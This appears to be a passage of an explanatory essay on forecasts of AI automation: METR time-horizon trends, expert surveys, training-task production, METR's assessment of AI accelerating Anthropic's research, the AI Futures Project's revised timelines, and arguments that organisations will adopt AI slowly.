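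Slower growth is also possible. OpenAI's 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, a doubling time of roughly 20 months. At that rate, it would reach a full day in about eight years. But if the success rate on October's longer tasks had been three percentage points lower, the fitted curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about six months and a full day in about two years. The 80% trend is too uncertain to plan around until there is more data.

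These horizons also come from research and programming requests that staff at AI companies chose to delegate. The starting horizon for work in an insurance office would be different.

### Are long tasks just many short ones?

Forecasters disagree about whether horizons will keep growing at a steady rate once they reach weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a reason to expect faster growth. Cotra argues that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among themselves, because each action depends on the one before. A month of programming, in Cotra's view, divides fairly well, and work that takes years nearly always consists of smaller projects. If so, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others doing the pieces.

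Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can do without that understanding could itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and records than a human team would, which could make up for some of the missing understanding.

Her own forecasts show how easily a change in the pace of progress can surprise experts. In January 2026 she guessed that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. At least some of the time, it also solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours. In March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6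 months from February, it would reach about 80 hours in December, much closer to her revised guess than to her original one.

### The question changes the date

Experts' forecasts depend on how the question defines automation. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance that by about 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by about 2138. The two dates are 77 years apart, though they ought to be close because occupations consist of tasks.

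When Grace and colleagues put the questions to 2,778 researchers in 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier, to 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all jobs, but they were still 69 years apart. The researchers answered before the advances of the past three years, so the dates themselves now have little value, but the gap still matters. Some respondents may have pictured a job as more than its list of tasks, or may have found it harder to imagine a world without lawyers than a machine that drafts contracts.

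### Making training tasks by the million

Mechanize's founders think automation will come mainly from producing training tasks in enormous numbers. In 2025 they compared the state of RL to that of language models before GPT-3, when developers trained a model separately for each job. GPT-3 had learned from so much text that it could pick up a new job from a few examples, and they expect the same of a model trained with RL on a large enough variety of tasks. One way to make tasks in bulk is to have models rebuild existing software and check each copy against the original program.

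Money does not seem to be the obstacle. The RL Feasibility Index has about 10,000 kinds of task left after removing physical work. Building 100 training tasks for each kind at $1,000 apiece would cost about $1 billion, and computing would add $2.4 billion at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task. Large developers can afford that. DeepSeek also reports that better tasks produced nearly all the gains from its latest RL, which broadly supports this approach.

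A hundred good training tasks may not exist for much of this work at any price. A rebuilt spreadsheet program can be judged against the original, but there is no such standard for advising a client or calming an angry employee. Broad automation would then depend on skills carrying over from work that can be scored. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the same mathematics training made one model better at planning and another worse. Those models were small, and the results from them and from GPT-3 don't show what happens after training on a million varied tasks.

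### AI that speeds up its own development

Another view is that developers will remove these obstacles faster than past trends suggest, because AI now does part of their research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff, according to extracts published by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

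METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI mostly assists people and does not yet run research by itself. One researcher said staff can find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which ones work.

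Staff estimates of the effect are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight. People had answered quickly, and a faster researcher doesn't speed up the company by the same factor. If a project is half writing code and half waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

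Ord makes the most specific objection to METR's estimate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Adjusted for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

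That reply may be right, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic could also have been partly catching up, since its acceleration looks smaller compared with other companies' models. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

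By the rule of thumb that Naam cites, the time horizon doubles each time such an index rises by a fixed number of points. An index that rises 1.9 times as fast would therefore shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 3.7 months, while Ord's 1.4 would shorten it to five. At OpenAI, the faster rate would bring a time horizon of a full working day, at an 80% success rate, about seven months sooner.

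If AI keeps speeding up its own development, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, OpenAI's 80% horizon would reach a full day in about 20 months instead of 25. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study and it is not confident in this finding.

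### How far forecasters have moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates several times this year. Its April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and reduced the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months.

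By August the group had become wary of this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

METR's study then brought the dates forward again. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their various methods gave dates for its arrival from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

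Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's study. Such a surprise is a good reason to change one's mind, and also a reason to doubt the models. The group has also overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

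The more serious weakness is that almost all the evidence concerns work that is easy to score, including the programming and the test results behind METR's estimate. Much white-collar work is not easy to score. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that AI progress has accelerated sharply but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, but Anthropic says it already has. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company postponed training its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker* also notes that no outsider can confirm either date. Even if the delay is real, six weeks is small compared with the differences between the forecasts. Anthropic wants Congress to impose a mandatory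 wait of 60 to 90 days for each frontier model, which would matter more.

### The pace of people and organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how soon its effects are felt. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. There they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, rather than with a separate species.

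AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Most office work has similar delays, and a model's higher test scores don't by themselves shorten them. Before a company automates its expense claims, it has to connect the system to its accounts, decide who is responsible for wrong payments and satisfy its auditors. OpenAI says that even for the jobs it rates most at risk, employers would have to redesign their procedures, manage errors and find out whether automation is cheaper.

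Kapoor and colleagues also question the capability forecasts. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve. This doubt is separate from the argument about organisations, because the clinical trials would take just as long even if agents soon succeeded at open-ended work.

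Organisations may delay automation much less if the system can do the whole job. Much of the delay comes from fitting a partly capable tool into work that people still do, with the hand-overs and checks that Demirer and colleagues describe. A new firm that starts with agents has no old procedures to redesign, and could take customers from firms that must redesign theirs. AI companies adopted agents quickly because the people who build the tools also use them, and no regulator has to approve each experiment.

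Competition of this kind works only where customers are free to switch and the law allows it. A new drug company still has to run trials. Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest examining such rules and perhaps reforming them, for instance by asking what prevents more testing by computer simulation. If a company's auditors require a named employee to approve every payment, a person will keep approving expense claims until that requirement changes, however reliable the system becomes.
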